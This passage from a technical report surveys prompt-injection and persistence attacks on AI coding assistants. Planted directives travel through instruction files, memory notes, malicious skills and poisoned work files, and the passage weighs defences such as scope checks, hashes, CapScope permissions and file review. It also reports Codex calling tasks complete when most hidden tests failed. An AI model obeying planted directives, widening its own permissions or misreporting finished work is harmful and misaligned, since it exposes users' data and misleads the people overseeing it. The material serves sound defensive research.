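The researchers also planted two different directives in one sequence. Both survived in 93.3% of sequences with Opus, 81.7% with Haiku, 40.0% with GPT-5.5 and 23.3% with GPT-5.2. When the directive to install an outdated package came first, Opus followed it in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%, but neither model ever followed it when the login key directive came first. The researchers suggest that the blatant login key directive made the models suspicious. Since the models keep no memory between sessions, any such suspicion must have come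 from the files, either from the directive itself or from a security rule that a model had written in response.

### Instructions in ordinary work files

Planted text can also reach a later session through an ordinary file that the assistant must read for its task. Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, tested this with pairs of tasks. In one pair, the user first asks for a summary of customer support records and then, in a new session, asks the assistant to submit the summary to a support portal. A malicious skill in the first session adds an instruction to the summary to send a second copy elsewhere. The assistant has to open the summary to submit it, so l is close to 1 for that task even though the program never loads the file automatically.

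The team built 270 cases from 30 such pairs and ran them with seven models in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, 1,890 runs in total. The work files included databases and spreadsheets as well as text. The attacker achieved their goal in 64.7% of runs. In 50.2%, they did so through the whole intended chain, from the first session to the file to the second session.

| What the work file contained | Example | Attack succeeded | Through the whole chain |
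|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | A note asking for a second copy of a summary | 66.3% | 49.5% |
| Data the task shouldn't include | Private records in a package for a contractor | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| A false fact | A software fault marked as resolved when it was still open | 68.3% | 61.0% |

False facts were the most likely to make it through the whole chain, and they are also the hardest to find afterwards. A search of the files for suspicious instructions would not catch one wrong entry in a status table, because the entry isn't an instruction.

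In 53.0% of runs, the assistant both finished the user's work and achieved the attacker's goal, so a completed task doesn't mean that the session was not compromised.

The attacker in this experiment had a large advantage. The user had installed two malicious skills, and the second told the assistant to use what the first had left behind. An attacker who controls only the first skill would probably succeed less often. The assistants also ran without anyone approving their actions.

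The team tested two defences on Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. Telling the assistant which skill had influenced a file lowered the attack success rate only from 77.4% to 73.3%. Having a separate model check each proposed operation against the user's request and the original records lowered it to 25.9%, and using both defences lowered it to 17.4%. Knowing where a file's instructions came from is evidently not enough to determine whether the user wants them carried out. Across three assistants, the combined defence took up about 40% of the running time.

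### Notes the assistant writes and files people write

Claude Code and Codex keep their own notes, which later sessions load alongside the instruction files. *Bad Memory* treats the notes and the instruction files as different targets. The assistant manages the notes, usually in a hidden folder inside the user's home folder, and the user may not know what they contain. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are visible, and a project's Git history normally records every change to them.

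The paper cites a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's notes and added a hook that ran when the user submitted a prompt. The changes affected every project on the machine and survived a restart. Anthropic blocked this route in version 2.1.50.

| | Notes the assistant writes | Instruction files people write |
|---|---|---|
| Usual location | A folder the program manages | The project, or the user's home folder |
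| Who is likely to notice a change | The user, if they know where to look | Anyone who reads the project's changes |
| History to restore from | Often none | Git history, if the file is in the project |
| Who can close a route into the file | The vendor, by changing how the program writes notes | Mostly the user and the project, since the files are meant to be editable |

Planted text in a project's AGENTS.md can reach every colleague, but any of them may notice it. Planted text in the assistant's notes usually affects one person, possibly in every project, and nobody else will see it. Investigators who start with the repository can therefore overlook the notes more easily.

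The distinction is less clear in practice, because assistants also edit the files that people write. The *Bad Memory* workspace included a directive for assistants to record anything useful in its instruction and knowledge files. After a few months, the user may not know which lines a person chose, and the model may be unable to distinguish them.

### Why deleting a malicious skill may not be enough

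In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues sort the threats from skills into 19 scenarios. They place two of these under persistence, but two others also complicate recovery:

| Scenario | What complicates recovery | What a remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| A skill writes to memory files | Directives remain in AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or similar files | Changes to individual products |
| A skill changes the configuration | Hooks, advance approvals or redirected traffic remain | Changes to individual products |
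| Copies outlast a takedown | The skill is still in other repositories and directories, and on users' machines | An open problem |
| The skill changes after installation | The version that ran may differ from the one the user approved | A change to the skills standard |

Once a skill has written to AGENTS.md, the assistant can't tell whether the user or the skill wrote the text. Deleting the skill stops the program from loading SKILL.md but doesn't change AGENTS.md. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm caused the same problem by rewriting assistants' files.

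A skill is a folder of ordinary files, so copies of it can remain elsewhere after a platform takes it down. In the July 2026 campaign that Zenity Labs reported, the platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of being notified. By then, the same installation file was in seven places, and other sites had copied the listing. A user who deletes the skill could install it again from one of those copies.

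A skill's approval is tied to its name, so it still applies if the text changes after installation. Such a change mainly affects any later investigation. Someone who opens SKILL.md may find a harmless version and conclude that nothing happened, even though an earlier version wrote a directive into the user's files.

### What a clean-up has to check

The studies give a fairly specific picture of where planted text and its effects can end up:

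| Where to look | What may be there |
|---|---|
| Instruction files in the project, its subfolders and the home folder | The directive, possibly reworded or moved from another file |
| The assistant's own notes | A saved version of the directive, or a temporary rule that has become permanent |
| Settings files | Hooks, tool servers, advance approvals or a changed server address |
| Other skills | Skills that the assistant added or changed at the directive's request |
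| Source code and installed packages | Code or packages that the assistant added while following the directive |
| Summaries, databases and reports from affected sessions | Notes for later tasks, misplaced data or false facts |

Comparing each file with a copy from before the compromise is safer than only searching for the directive's original wording, because assistants paraphrase what they save. Li and colleagues recommend checksums to detect edits to memory and configuration files. These help only if someone recorded them while the files were clean, and they can't distinguish a planted line from one the user added. Work files must be checked against the original records, because a false status can look normal.

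MemSecBench tested whether an assistant can clean up its own poisoned memory when asked. It gave every assistant the same neutral request, which didn't name the bad entry, then checked the memory itself, disregarding what the assistant claimed to have done.

The assistants removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they kept all the legitimate memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, they removed or neutralised the malicious content but also lost something the user needed. If the lost entry is a safety precaution, such as a rule to confirm before sharing data, the repair leaves the user less protected.

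The share of complete repairs ranged from 21.2% to 93.3%, depending on the combination. A strong model does not guarantee a complete repair: GPT-5.5 with the A-MEM memory system reached 93.3% in OpenClaw but only 24.0% in Hermes. The six combinations that kept memory in the assistant's own files, which most resemble instruction files, averaged 56.6%.

A user who points to the exact lines would probably get a better result than these neutral requests did. If the instruction file is in Git, restoring a version from before the attack can remove the directive and keep the older rules. The user has to know when the attack began and put back any legitimate edits made since. The assistant's notes often have no earlier version to restore, so the user has to read what remains and decide which entries are still true.

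## Limiting where instructions apply and what they can trigger

Cleaning up after a planted directive is slow and often incomplete, so it makes sense to limit in advance how many sessions a directive can reach and what the assistant can do after reading it. Narrowing the scope of instruction files takes little effort but protects least. Protecting the files against changes helps more, and permissions that the program checks outside the model help most, though they slow the work down.

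### Fewer always-on instructions

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found general instruction files such as AGENTS.md in 90.6% of its sample of 2,853 repositories. These files were often the only kind of configuration in a repository.

These files tend to collect text that most sessions don't need. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files of 100 popular repositories. In 35% of them, the checks found specialised instructions that belonged in a skill but loaded in every session. The checks also rated 42% of the files as too long, with a threshold of 200 lines, which Anthropic recommends staying under. One project had proposed cutting its file from 598 lines to 149.

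Developers usually shorten instruction files to save money and keep important rules visible to the model. Shortening also helps security, because a planted line is easier to spot among 149 lines than among 598. To shorten a file, developers can move a rule about page components to a file that loads only for the components folder, or turn a release procedure into a skill.

User-level files need the most restraint because they load in every project. Cursor suggests using them for personal preferences, such as concise replies. If the file contains only three lines about tone, a fourth about running a script is easy to spot. The drawback is that conventions shared by several projects must be repeated in each one.

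Narrowly scoping a project's existing instruction files doesn't restrict an attacker who can add a new one, because the attacker writes the new file's frontmatter. Mini Shai-Hulud created its own always-on rule for Cursor. Narrow scope helps when the attacker can only add a line to an existing narrowly scoped file, or when a project has so few always-on files that people would notice a new one.

Narrow rules are also less reliable, at least in Cursor. In a forum thread, *"Apply to specific files" Rules do not appear to be applied?*, a user reported that rules with globs didn't load until they were made always-on. *Cannot see full list of active rules* describes the opposite fault: rules with globs were active when no matching file was open. These are individual reports, and later versions may behave differently. But developers whose rules fail to load will be tempted to make them always-on,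 either to keep a security rule active or to avoid debugging globs.

### Is an always-on rule with a catch-all glob suspicious?

After analysing the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, Tenable advised security teams to treat any Cursor rule that combines `alwaysApply: true` with a broad glob as a high-severity finding. The worm's rule used the glob `**/*`, and Tenable claims that no legitimate project setup rule needs this combination.

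The claim is literally correct, because the glob adds nothing to an always-on rule, but people often fill in fields they don't need. In *alwaysApply*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that always-on rules had stopped loading after an update, and posted one with the same two settings the worm used. The rule, part of a memory system for the assistant, was labeled highest priority and required the assistant to call an outside tool before doing anything else in a new conversation. A hurried reviewer could easily have taken it for an attack.

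A member of Cursor's team replied that the glob was unnecessary and could make some versions classify the rule by its glob instead of as always-on. Removing the globs from always-on rules had already fixed the problem in a few cases. The *Cursor rule* documentation for lintai, a program that checks assistants' configuration files, lists combining a glob with the always-on setting as a warning-level quality problem that makes a rule's scope harder to understand.

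Apparently nobody has published a count of harmless rules with this pair of settings. Sun and colleagues coded only 14 rules in Cursor's current format. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) collected 1,876 such rules from 401 repositories, an average of 4.7 per repository. At that average, a company with 200 repositories would have about 940 rules. If 2% of them had the pair for no good reason, Tenable's check would raise about 19 high-severity alarms on the first day, and quite possibly none of them would be attacks.

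Those alarms would be easy to clear. Someone would have to read each rule, but could then delete the glob from the harmless ones without narrowing their scope. After that clean-up, a new rule with the pair would be unusual enough to be worth reviewing. Tenable's check is therefore useful, but "high severity" is too strong a rating for a combination that ordinary users also write.

Missed attacks are a bigger problem than false alarms. An attacker can leave out the redundant glob and still reach just as many chats, so the check detects a pattern specific to this worm rather than broad scope in general. A check for broad scope would flag every new always-on rule and its equivalents in other products, such as a Claude Code rule without a `paths` field. It would also flag many legitimate rules, such as Cursor's own example of an always-on rule, which requires a copyright header in every source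 file. A more selective check would also compare each rule with its previous version and prioritise any whose scope had widened.

Scope checks can also add to an already noisy list of warnings. Ned C reports 998 issues in 15 projects, or about 67 per project, in *I ran cursor-doctor on 50 real projects. Here's what broke*, a post that also promotes his checking program. Another program, announced in *I built a linter for cursor rules (npx cursor-lint)*, reports a missing `alwaysApply: true` as a mistake. Tenable's check can flag the same setting when it is present, so a team that ran both could get a warning either way.

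Narrowing an instruction's scope makes it load less often but doesn't make it harmless. An instruction limited to the payments folder still loads whenever the assistant handles payment code. Scope also doesn't limit what the assistant can do after reading the instruction. In Forever Security's test, Codex was working in one folder when it changed the settings for the whole computer.

### Protecting the files from changes

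In 2025, planted text could lead coding assistants to loosen their own settings. An assistant can help prevent this by asking the user before it changes an instruction or settings file. Claude Code does this in manual mode but leaves most of these decisions to a classifier in auto mode.

Requiring approval for every rule change makes a feature that some products advertise less convenient. Cursor, for example, encourages users to have the assistant write rules from the chat, and to tag Cursor on a GitHub issue or pull request when a rule needs updating. The loss of convenience may be small if a team's rules seldom change.

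Approval also works only while the user leaves it on. In October 2026, Dhuri ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with their permission prompts off, using a launch option that each product provides. In Codex, the option he used also removes the sandbox.

Even when it is on, the assistant's approval prompt covers only changes that the assistant itself makes:

| Who or what changes the file | Does the assistant ask? | What else could stop the change |
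|---|---|---|
| The assistant, with its editing tool | Yes, if the permission mode requires it | A rule that blocks writes to that path |
| A command the assistant runs | Only about the command, if at all | A sandbox that makes the file read-only |
| A package's installation script | Not about the script's own changes | Installing packages without running their scripts |
| A library that runs during the build | Not about the library's own changes | A build environment that can't write to the file |
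| A colleague's commit | No | Review before the change is merged |

Tenable recommends installing packages without running their scripts, which would have blocked the entry route in the campaign it analysed. However, some packages need those scripts to finish setup. The measure also wouldn't have stopped NVIDIA's test library, which wrote its AGENTS.md during the build.

A list of protected files also has to cover more names than a developer might expect. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven assistants, found that OpenHands reads AGENTS.md files and Cursor's older `.cursorrules` format. OpenCode can load instruction files from a web address, where protection on the developer's machine has no effect. Hermes looks for its own `.hermes.md` first and uses the first kind of file it finds. If someone adds a `.hermes.md` to a project that has only an AGENTS.md,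 Hermes will load the new file instead. Protection therefore has to stop anyone from creating such files as well as editing existing ones.

When Hermes loads an instruction file, it scans the file for patterns typical of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. This is safer than loading the rest of a suspicious file, but a false alarm removes all the project's guidance from the session, including its security rules. An attacker who can edit the file might trigger the block on purpose to remove those rules.

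### What an organisation can lock

Files on a developer's machine are hard to protect from software that runs with the developer's access. An organisation can avoid part of this problem by keeping important instructions elsewhere. Cursor, for example, keeps Team Rules in a web dashboard, so a malicious package can't change them by editing a file in the project or the home folder.

An administrator can enforce a Team Rule so that members can't switch it off, but this doesn't block other rules. If an attacker plants a project rule that adds a step to a task, the Team Rule may not cover that step, in which case its precedence over project rules makes no difference. Cursor warns that guidance for the assistant should not be a team's only security control.

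Central control also increases the damage if an attacker gets into the administrator's account, so the dashboard needs strong access control. If 20 developers each run 50 sessions a week, a Team Rule without a glob would reach all 1,000 sessions, while one developer's user-level file would reach 50. Even without an attack, an enforced rule may not suit every project.

### Does a protective sentence hold?

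A team might add a sentence forbidding dangerous actions to its instruction file. Dhuri set out to compare this with a gate. In Dhuri's experiment, the gate was a filter between the assistant and a simulated online service, and it blocked forbidden requests using fixed rules, without a language model.

Four assistants worked on small projects with a one-page instruction file, but only Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) took part in the security tests. These confronted them with four temptations:

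- The permitted route to a service refused the request, while an old route marked "do not use" would have worked.
- The assistant's access token had expired or didn't fit the task, but the project contained a more powerful one and the address of a destructive function.
- Text in the project or in the service's replies told the assistant to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented third-party package.

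The protective file included a sentence about the temptation being tested in that run. Other runs had no file or a neutral one of similar length. Each assistant faced every temptation in five projects, which gave 15 runs per temptation for each kind of file.

The experiment couldn't settle whether the sentence holds. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with no file and those with the protective file always went through the gate for the first three temptations. He could count attempts, but he couldn't tell what the assistants would have achieved without the gate. Assistants tried to cross the line in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the protective one, a difference too small to support a conclusion. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request.

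One result hints that the sentence had an effect. In all five runs of the second test without a file, OpenCode used a token it had found in the project. With the protective file, it tried this in one run of five, and the gate blocked the request. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything. The assistants asked a person before a destructive action no more often with the file (8 of 15 runs) than without it (11 of 15).

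The file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests by about a third. In 11 of its 36 work steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. For Claude Code, the file added only about three cents to a three-step task that cost 78 cents without it.

The gate was reliable because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. A team can do the same for a known destructive function, but it cannot list every harmful change to source code. The assistants' own permission prompts were switched off, so the experiment did not measure how much protection they would have added.

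### ContextCov: turning written rules into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a program that converts sentences in an instruction file into checks that other software can enforce. It works in four steps:

1. The program splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", the rule applies only to backend tests.
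2. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it by what it governs, such as commands, code style or the structure of the project.
3. A coding assistant writes a check for each rule. Developers can read, change or disable the checks before using them.
4. While the assistant works, the checks intercept forbidden commands and examine the code. The assistant receives an explanation of each violation and can correct its work.

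For rules that depend on what code is meant to do, ContextCov uses a language model to judge the change and issues only a warning.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug fixes from 12 Python projects, using OpenCode with GPT-5.2. The bugs were older than instruction files, so a language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each project from its existing documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks from these files.

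| | Rules in the prompt only | Another model reviews the work | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The compliance figures favour ContextCov because violations were counted using its own checks, and the assistant had up to five rounds to satisfy those checks before the count. Human reviewers judged 82.8% of a sample of 384 violations flagged in the projects' existing code to be real, so about one in six was a false alarm. Part of the improvement may therefore be better compliance with mistaken checks. The number of bugs fixed was measured with the benchmark's own tests, so it is better evidence that the checks didn't interfere with bug fixing.

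Besides the extra 94 seconds per task, developers have to deal with strict readings of vague rules. ContextCov treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three competing package managers throughout the project. A developer who meant the rule for one folder has to rewrite it or add an exception.

ContextCov does not defend against planted directives. Sharma assumes that authorised maintainers wrote the instruction file and that the repository is not hostile. If an attacker adds a rule against running a security scanner, ContextCov could turn that rule into a check that blocks the scanner. The method is useful for making an assistant follow a protective rule, provided someone has already established who wrote the rule.

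### CapScope: separate permissions for each session

CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, sets an assistant's permissions before it reads any of the project's files, and planted text can't extend them later. The system doesn't try to determine which text is trustworthy.

It is designed for assistants that divide a job among several sessions. A coordinating session might have one helper session run the tests and another edit the code. Each session has its own list of permissions, which the program stores outside the model's context. A permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of action (read, write or run a command) and φ is a condition that the file path or command must meet. For example, a permission can allow writing only inside the `src` folder.

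1. **Set the ceiling.** A separate call to a language model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the whole task needs. Ordinary program code checks the prediction and fixes it as the ceiling, D.
2. **Give each helper a share.** When the coordinating session delegates a subtask, it requests a set of permissions, C′. The program may add some that the helper's role requires. It then grants only those that fall within the ceiling: {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}. Here c′ ⪯ c means that c′ allows the same kind of action as c and is no broader.
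3. **Check every action.** When a session tries to use a tool, the program looks for a matching permission on that session's own list. If there is none, it blocks the action and tells the model so. It checks each part of a combined command separately, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover a second command attached to them.

In the forged signing-key example from the start of this report, the helper that runs the tests reads the attacker's notice. It may try to replace the key, but it isn't allowed to write files. The helper that repairs the code can write files, but it hasn't read the test output. A single permission list for the whole task would have to allow both testing and editing, so the helper that read the notice could change the key.

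Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs with qwen3.5-flash, a small, fast model. They tried the planted text in five places and ran each combination of repair and place three times, for a total of 75 runs for each way of setting permissions. The text asked for plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own tools.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Average time |
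|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list for the task, shared by all sessions | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped because it named familiar dangers, such as deleting folders, and the attacks used ordinary project actions. With CapScope, the model still followed the planted text and attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the program stopped nearly all of these attempts.

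All the successful attacks under CapScope came through AGENTS.md, where 3 of 15 attempts (20%) succeeded, compared with 11 of 15 under the shared list. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. At 20%, a directive that stayed in AGENTS.md for ten independent sessions would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The overall rate of 4% therefore understates the risk from poisoned instruction files. Planted skills succeeded in none of their 15 runs, compared with seven successes under the shared list.

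AGENTS.md is probably the hardest case because the coordinating session reads it before granting permissions. Planted text can influence how that session describes a subtask, which may lead it to give a helper a permission the attacker wants. That permission must still fall within the task's permission ceiling, so a task that never needs to write outside `src` shouldn't lead to permission to edit the assistant's settings. The ceiling applies only to that task, whereas folder trust carries over to later sessions.

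CapScope doesn't prevent an allowed action from doing harm. Permission to run tests includes permission to run whatever code is in the test files, which is how Zhu and colleagues' attacks stole data. CapScope also doesn't keep files secret, because the search commands it allows can reach files outside the folders a session may read. Addressing both problems requires a sandbox in addition to CapScope.

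On average, runs with limits took more than twice as long as runs without them, partly because the model tried again after refusals. Five runs reached the 15-minute time limit. Seven repairs failed, two of them because the predicted permissions left out the right to edit the source code. Such omissions would probably be more common in larger jobs, such as replacing a library throughout a project, because the permissions they need are harder to predict from file names.

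A user could fix an omission by approving one extra permission, and could stop repeated attempts by rejecting the first. The experiment had no user to approve or reject requests, so it didn't measure how long this would take or how often users would approve an attacker's request.

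## Reviewing changes to instruction files

CapScope and similar limits reduce the damage a planted directive can do, but someone still has to decide which sentences belong in an instruction file. In a shared project, the best time to decide is during pull request review, when a person can compare the old text with the new before any colleague's assistant loads the change.

### From proposal to merge

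A full review policy has five steps:

1. The team lists every file its assistants read, including skills, their scripts and settings files. Any pull request that adds or changes a listed file gets extra checks.
2. A named owner has to approve the change, even if someone else has already approved the rest of the pull request.
3. A program searches the file for hidden characters and displays any it finds.
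4. Another program compares the file's scope before and after the change. If the scope has widened, the owner decides on that separately.
5. After the merge, the team records a hash of the file. Before an assistant runs, a script computes the hash again and stops if the two differ.

Listing the files that need review is easy to get wrong because published lists have gaps. Tenable names six paths whose changes should need sign-off, but omits AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Claude Code's rules folder. A guide by the GitHub organisation devopsabcs-engineering assigns owners to AGENTS.md and SKILL.md files but not to CLAUDE.md or Cursor's rules. The guide's automatic scan uses a second list, which omits AGENTS.md, so a pull request that changes only that file wouldn't start the scan. A team is better off writing one list of the files its own assistants load and using it for every step of the review.

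Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra suggest a stricter list, specifying which assistant files a repository may contain. If someone added a `.hermes.md`, a check against this list would reject it even if nobody on the team had heard of Hermes, whereas a list of protected paths would let it through.

For the second step, GitHub supports a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns paths to people or teams. The guide warns that the file's entries are only advisory unless the repository's branch protection settings make review mandatory. CODEOWNERS itself also needs an owner, because otherwise a contributor could remove a path from the list in one pull request and edit the unprotected file in the next. The guide's example doesn't assign one.

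For the third step, a team needs its own check, because GitHub's warning about hidden characters may not appear in pull requests. The guide recommends Microsoft's open-source Agent Package Manager, which rates tag characters as critical but most zero-width characters as warnings. In the setup the guide describes, the check fails on critical findings. The TrapDoor files used zero-width characters, so a team should have warnings block a merge too. This needn't cause many false alarms, because the tool already gives joiners between emoji a lower rating.

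### An invented pull request

Suppose five developers work on the online shop from the earlier example. They have a Claude Code rule in `.claude/rules` with a `paths` field that limits it to the payments folder. A contributor opens a pull request that changes twelve files, mostly tests for refunds. The pull request also deletes the rule's `paths` field and adds a one-sentence instruction to format dates with a package that the contributor controls. The instruction looks ordinary because receipts contain dates.

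The deletion is only two lines long, but it changes where every sentence in the file applies. If each of the team's five developers runs ten sessions a week in the shop, two of which touch payments, the old rule loads in 10 of the team's 50 weekly sessions, while the new one loads in all 50.

With the field deleted, the assistant may also add the package to a newsletter page or an internal report. A new import attracts less attention there than in payments code, which probably gets the closest review in the shop.

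| Step | Result for this pull request |
|---|---|
| List of files | Separates the rule from the eleven other files, if the list includes `.claude/rules` |
| Owner's approval | Brings in a responsible person, who may still miss the deletion |
| Hidden characters | Finds nothing, because all the text is visible |
| Scope comparison | Reports that the rule will load in every session |
| Hash | Does nothing before the merge, then protects whatever text the owner approved |

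The scope comparison is the step that would reliably catch the deletion. It must compute the scope from the whole frontmatter, because a syntax error can also make a Claude Code rule load everywhere while the `paths` line stays the same. It must also run on every pull request. An attacker could first propose the sentence with the narrow scope intact, then delete the field a month later in a pull request that is presented as a tidy-up and contains no new text to review.

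The contributor may have a good reason for deleting the field, such as keeping the rule in the context after compaction. The owner can ask for the reason and restore the field if the answer isn't convincing. But restoring the field leaves the sentence active in the payments folder, where a malicious package could do the most harm. To judge whether the package is malicious, the owner has to find out who publishes it and why the shop needs it.

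Some reviewers already consider scope. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes one who asked for an on-demand rule instead of an always-on one. But only 3.2% of the human comments in the study concerned whether, or in which cases, an assistant would find or load a rule. A program can compare two scopes even when no reviewer thinks to ask about them.

### People or programs as reviewers

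Google, Tenable and NVIDIA all want tighter controls on these files, but they disagree about who should review changes. The *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a draft list of risks from the security non-profit OWASP, adds advice on skills.

| | Before the merge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A list of permitted files and automated review of changes | Restricted access for assistants to files and services |
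| Tenable | Mandatory sign-off on listed files | Hashes checked before any task that uses a language model |
| NVIDIA | Security agents that screen AI-written pull requests before people see them | Limits on writing to the files, and alerts about unexpected changes |
| OWASP | An inventory of skills | Pinned versions, hash checks and audit logs |

Tenable wants changes to assistants' instruction files to require the same sign-off as changes to the files that control automated builds. NVIDIA doubts that human review alone can keep up with the amount of code assistants produce. All three companies promote their own security tools, so it is worth looking for independent evidence on whether programs can review these changes.

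Yang and colleagues had human coders check 1,912 concerns that people had raised in 446 pull requests, such as a missing step or a rule the project didn't need. Three assistants then reviewed the same changes with access to the full repository. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the human concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised only 6.9%. Of the 38 security concerns, OpenCode and Claude Code found one each and Codex found none. No assistant found more than four of the 79 concerns about loading and scope.

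These figures probably understate the assistants' performance. A match required a quotation raising the same concern, and the assistants got no credit for valid problems that people had missed. Most of the human comments were about ordinary quality, and a purpose-built scanner might do better on attacks. Still, the result is a reason not to let a general-purpose assistant replace the owner.

An assistant that reviews a change to an instruction file may also load the proposed version as instructions to follow. Yang and colleagues report several cases in which the assistant followed the rules it was supposed to check. A safer setup would run the assistant with the old, approved file and give it the new one as data.

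A model may also refuse to examine a file. Tenable advises teams to treat a refusal as suspicious and check the file in a different way, because the Mini Shai-Hulud worm contained text apparently written to make models refuse.

Fixed programs are good at finding hidden characters, changed scopes, new links and new package names, but it is still better to have a person who knows the project decide whether a rule should exist.

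### Checking hashes before a session

Tenable recommends recording the hashes of instruction files when a team sets up a repository, then checking them in the automated pipeline before any task that uses a language model. If a file has changed, the pipeline stops until a person has reviewed the file.

Each approved edit changes the hash, so the team has to update its record. If the record is an ordinary file in the same repository, an attacker who can edit CLAUDE.md without review can update the hash in the same commit. The record therefore needs to have the same owners as the files it covers or be stored outside the repository. The files also have to be clean when the team records the hashes.

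In NVIDIA's test on Codex, the malicious library created a new AGENTS.md during the build. A check that compared only the recorded files would have passed, because none of them had changed. To catch the new file, the check would have had to reject unrecorded files and run again after the build, since the file didn't exist when the task began.

The pipeline check doesn't cover sessions on developers' own machines. A hook could run it there at the start of each session, but Mini Shai-Hulud rewrites the settings files where such a hook would be stored. A check that an organisation installs outside the developer's account would be harder to remove.

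### Changes that never reach a pull request

Several of the attacks described earlier avoided review altogether, or changed something after it.

| What changes | Why the pull request doesn't show it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| A project file that a package writes after the merge | Nobody has committed it | Hash checks that also reject new files |
| A user-level instruction or settings file | It exists only on one developer's machine | Monitoring of that machine |
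| A file in Downloads or another loose folder | It belongs to no repository | Starting assistants only in known projects |
| A web page that an instruction file links to | The link stays the same | A reviewed copy in the repository |
| A file that an attacker commits with a stolen token | The attacker skips the pull request | Branch protection on every branch people use |

For user-level files, NVIDIA suggests security software on the developer's machine that controls changes to configuration files, and alerts for unexpected changes. This moves part of the job of checking changes from the project's maintainers to whoever manages the company's computers. An open-source project has no one managing its contributors' computers and can't inspect their home folders.

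Skills can also get harmful code past an owner who reads only SKILL.md. *AgentSpy* (2026) uses a test collection of 202 poisoned skills and tasks, some of which keep the harmful commands in a separate script that SKILL.md tells the assistant to run. If the script comes with the skill, the owner can read it in the pull request. If the skill downloads it later, the owner can only refuse the download or ask for a fixed copy.

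### Pinned versions and repeat review

A team pins a skill or an imported rule by recording the exact version it has reviewed and accepting no other until someone approves the update. The malicious copies on skills.sh were harmless when people first installed them, and they could not have changed on a machine with a pinned version. OWASP recommends pinning together with hash checks to guard against "update drift", which it rates as a medium risk.

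Checking a skill only at installation misses later changes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found a revision history for 40% of the skills it sampled. Successive versions of these skills were typically less than three days apart, and 66% of the revisions came more than a week after the first version. A team that pins a frequently updated skill must therefore either review updates often or stay on an old version.

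A team that pins a skill to an old version also misses corrections. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) followed 16,244 skills in repositories and found that developers updated copied skills less often than ones they had written themselves. Pinning could make those updates even less frequent. It also doesn't freeze anything outside the skill. When the page linked from AIR's test skill changed, the skill would still have passed a check of its pinned files.

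Repeat review means rereading an instruction file when nobody has proposed a change to it. A product upgrade is a good time to do this because it can change which files load, as it did when Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md.

Outdated instructions can also do damage without an attacker. Xu and Wu found that in the 20 runs in which Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated file, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Someone who reread the instruction file after a major change to the code could have corrected it before Codex followed it.

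A repeat review should cover all of a project's instruction files together. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes Dawarich, a location-tracking app whose AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md require different programs for checking JavaScript formatting. In the paper's sample of 386 pairs of matching sections from such files, 16.1% gave different guidance. A planted difference wouldn't stand out among so many innocent ones.

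Rereading an instruction file is harder than reviewing a change to it because nothing marks the suspicious line. Including a short reason with each new directive would help. A later reviewer could then check whether the reason still holds, and would have grounds to question a line without one.

### How much work this would be

Estimates of the workload depend heavily on which projects the researchers counted.

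| Source | What they counted | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | Instruction sets of 5,942 popular projects | About 18 commits each on average |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 instruction files for three assistants | About 6 commits per CLAUDE.md, 4 per AGENTS.md and 3 per Copilot file on average |
| Shanto and colleagues | 448 files with changes in recorded pull requests | A median of two recorded changes; 40.4% had only one |
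| Sun and colleagues | 12,110 files in Cursor's older format | 67.3% never changed after creation |
| *From Registry to Repository* | 16,244 skills | 58.8% updated at least once within a year |

The averages in the first two rows are commits divided by files, so a few busy projects may raise them a lot. The projects Zarzycki studied are popular and active, while most of those Sun and colleagues studied are small and have one maintainer.

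A company with 50 repositories and 18 changes per repository in a year would have 900 reviews, or about 17 a week. At five minutes each, they would take 75 hours a year, or 25 hours with six changes per repository. The five minutes and the one-year period are assumptions. The number of reviews could be lower because several commits often share a pull request, but checking who publishes an unfamiliar package could easily take longer than five minutes.

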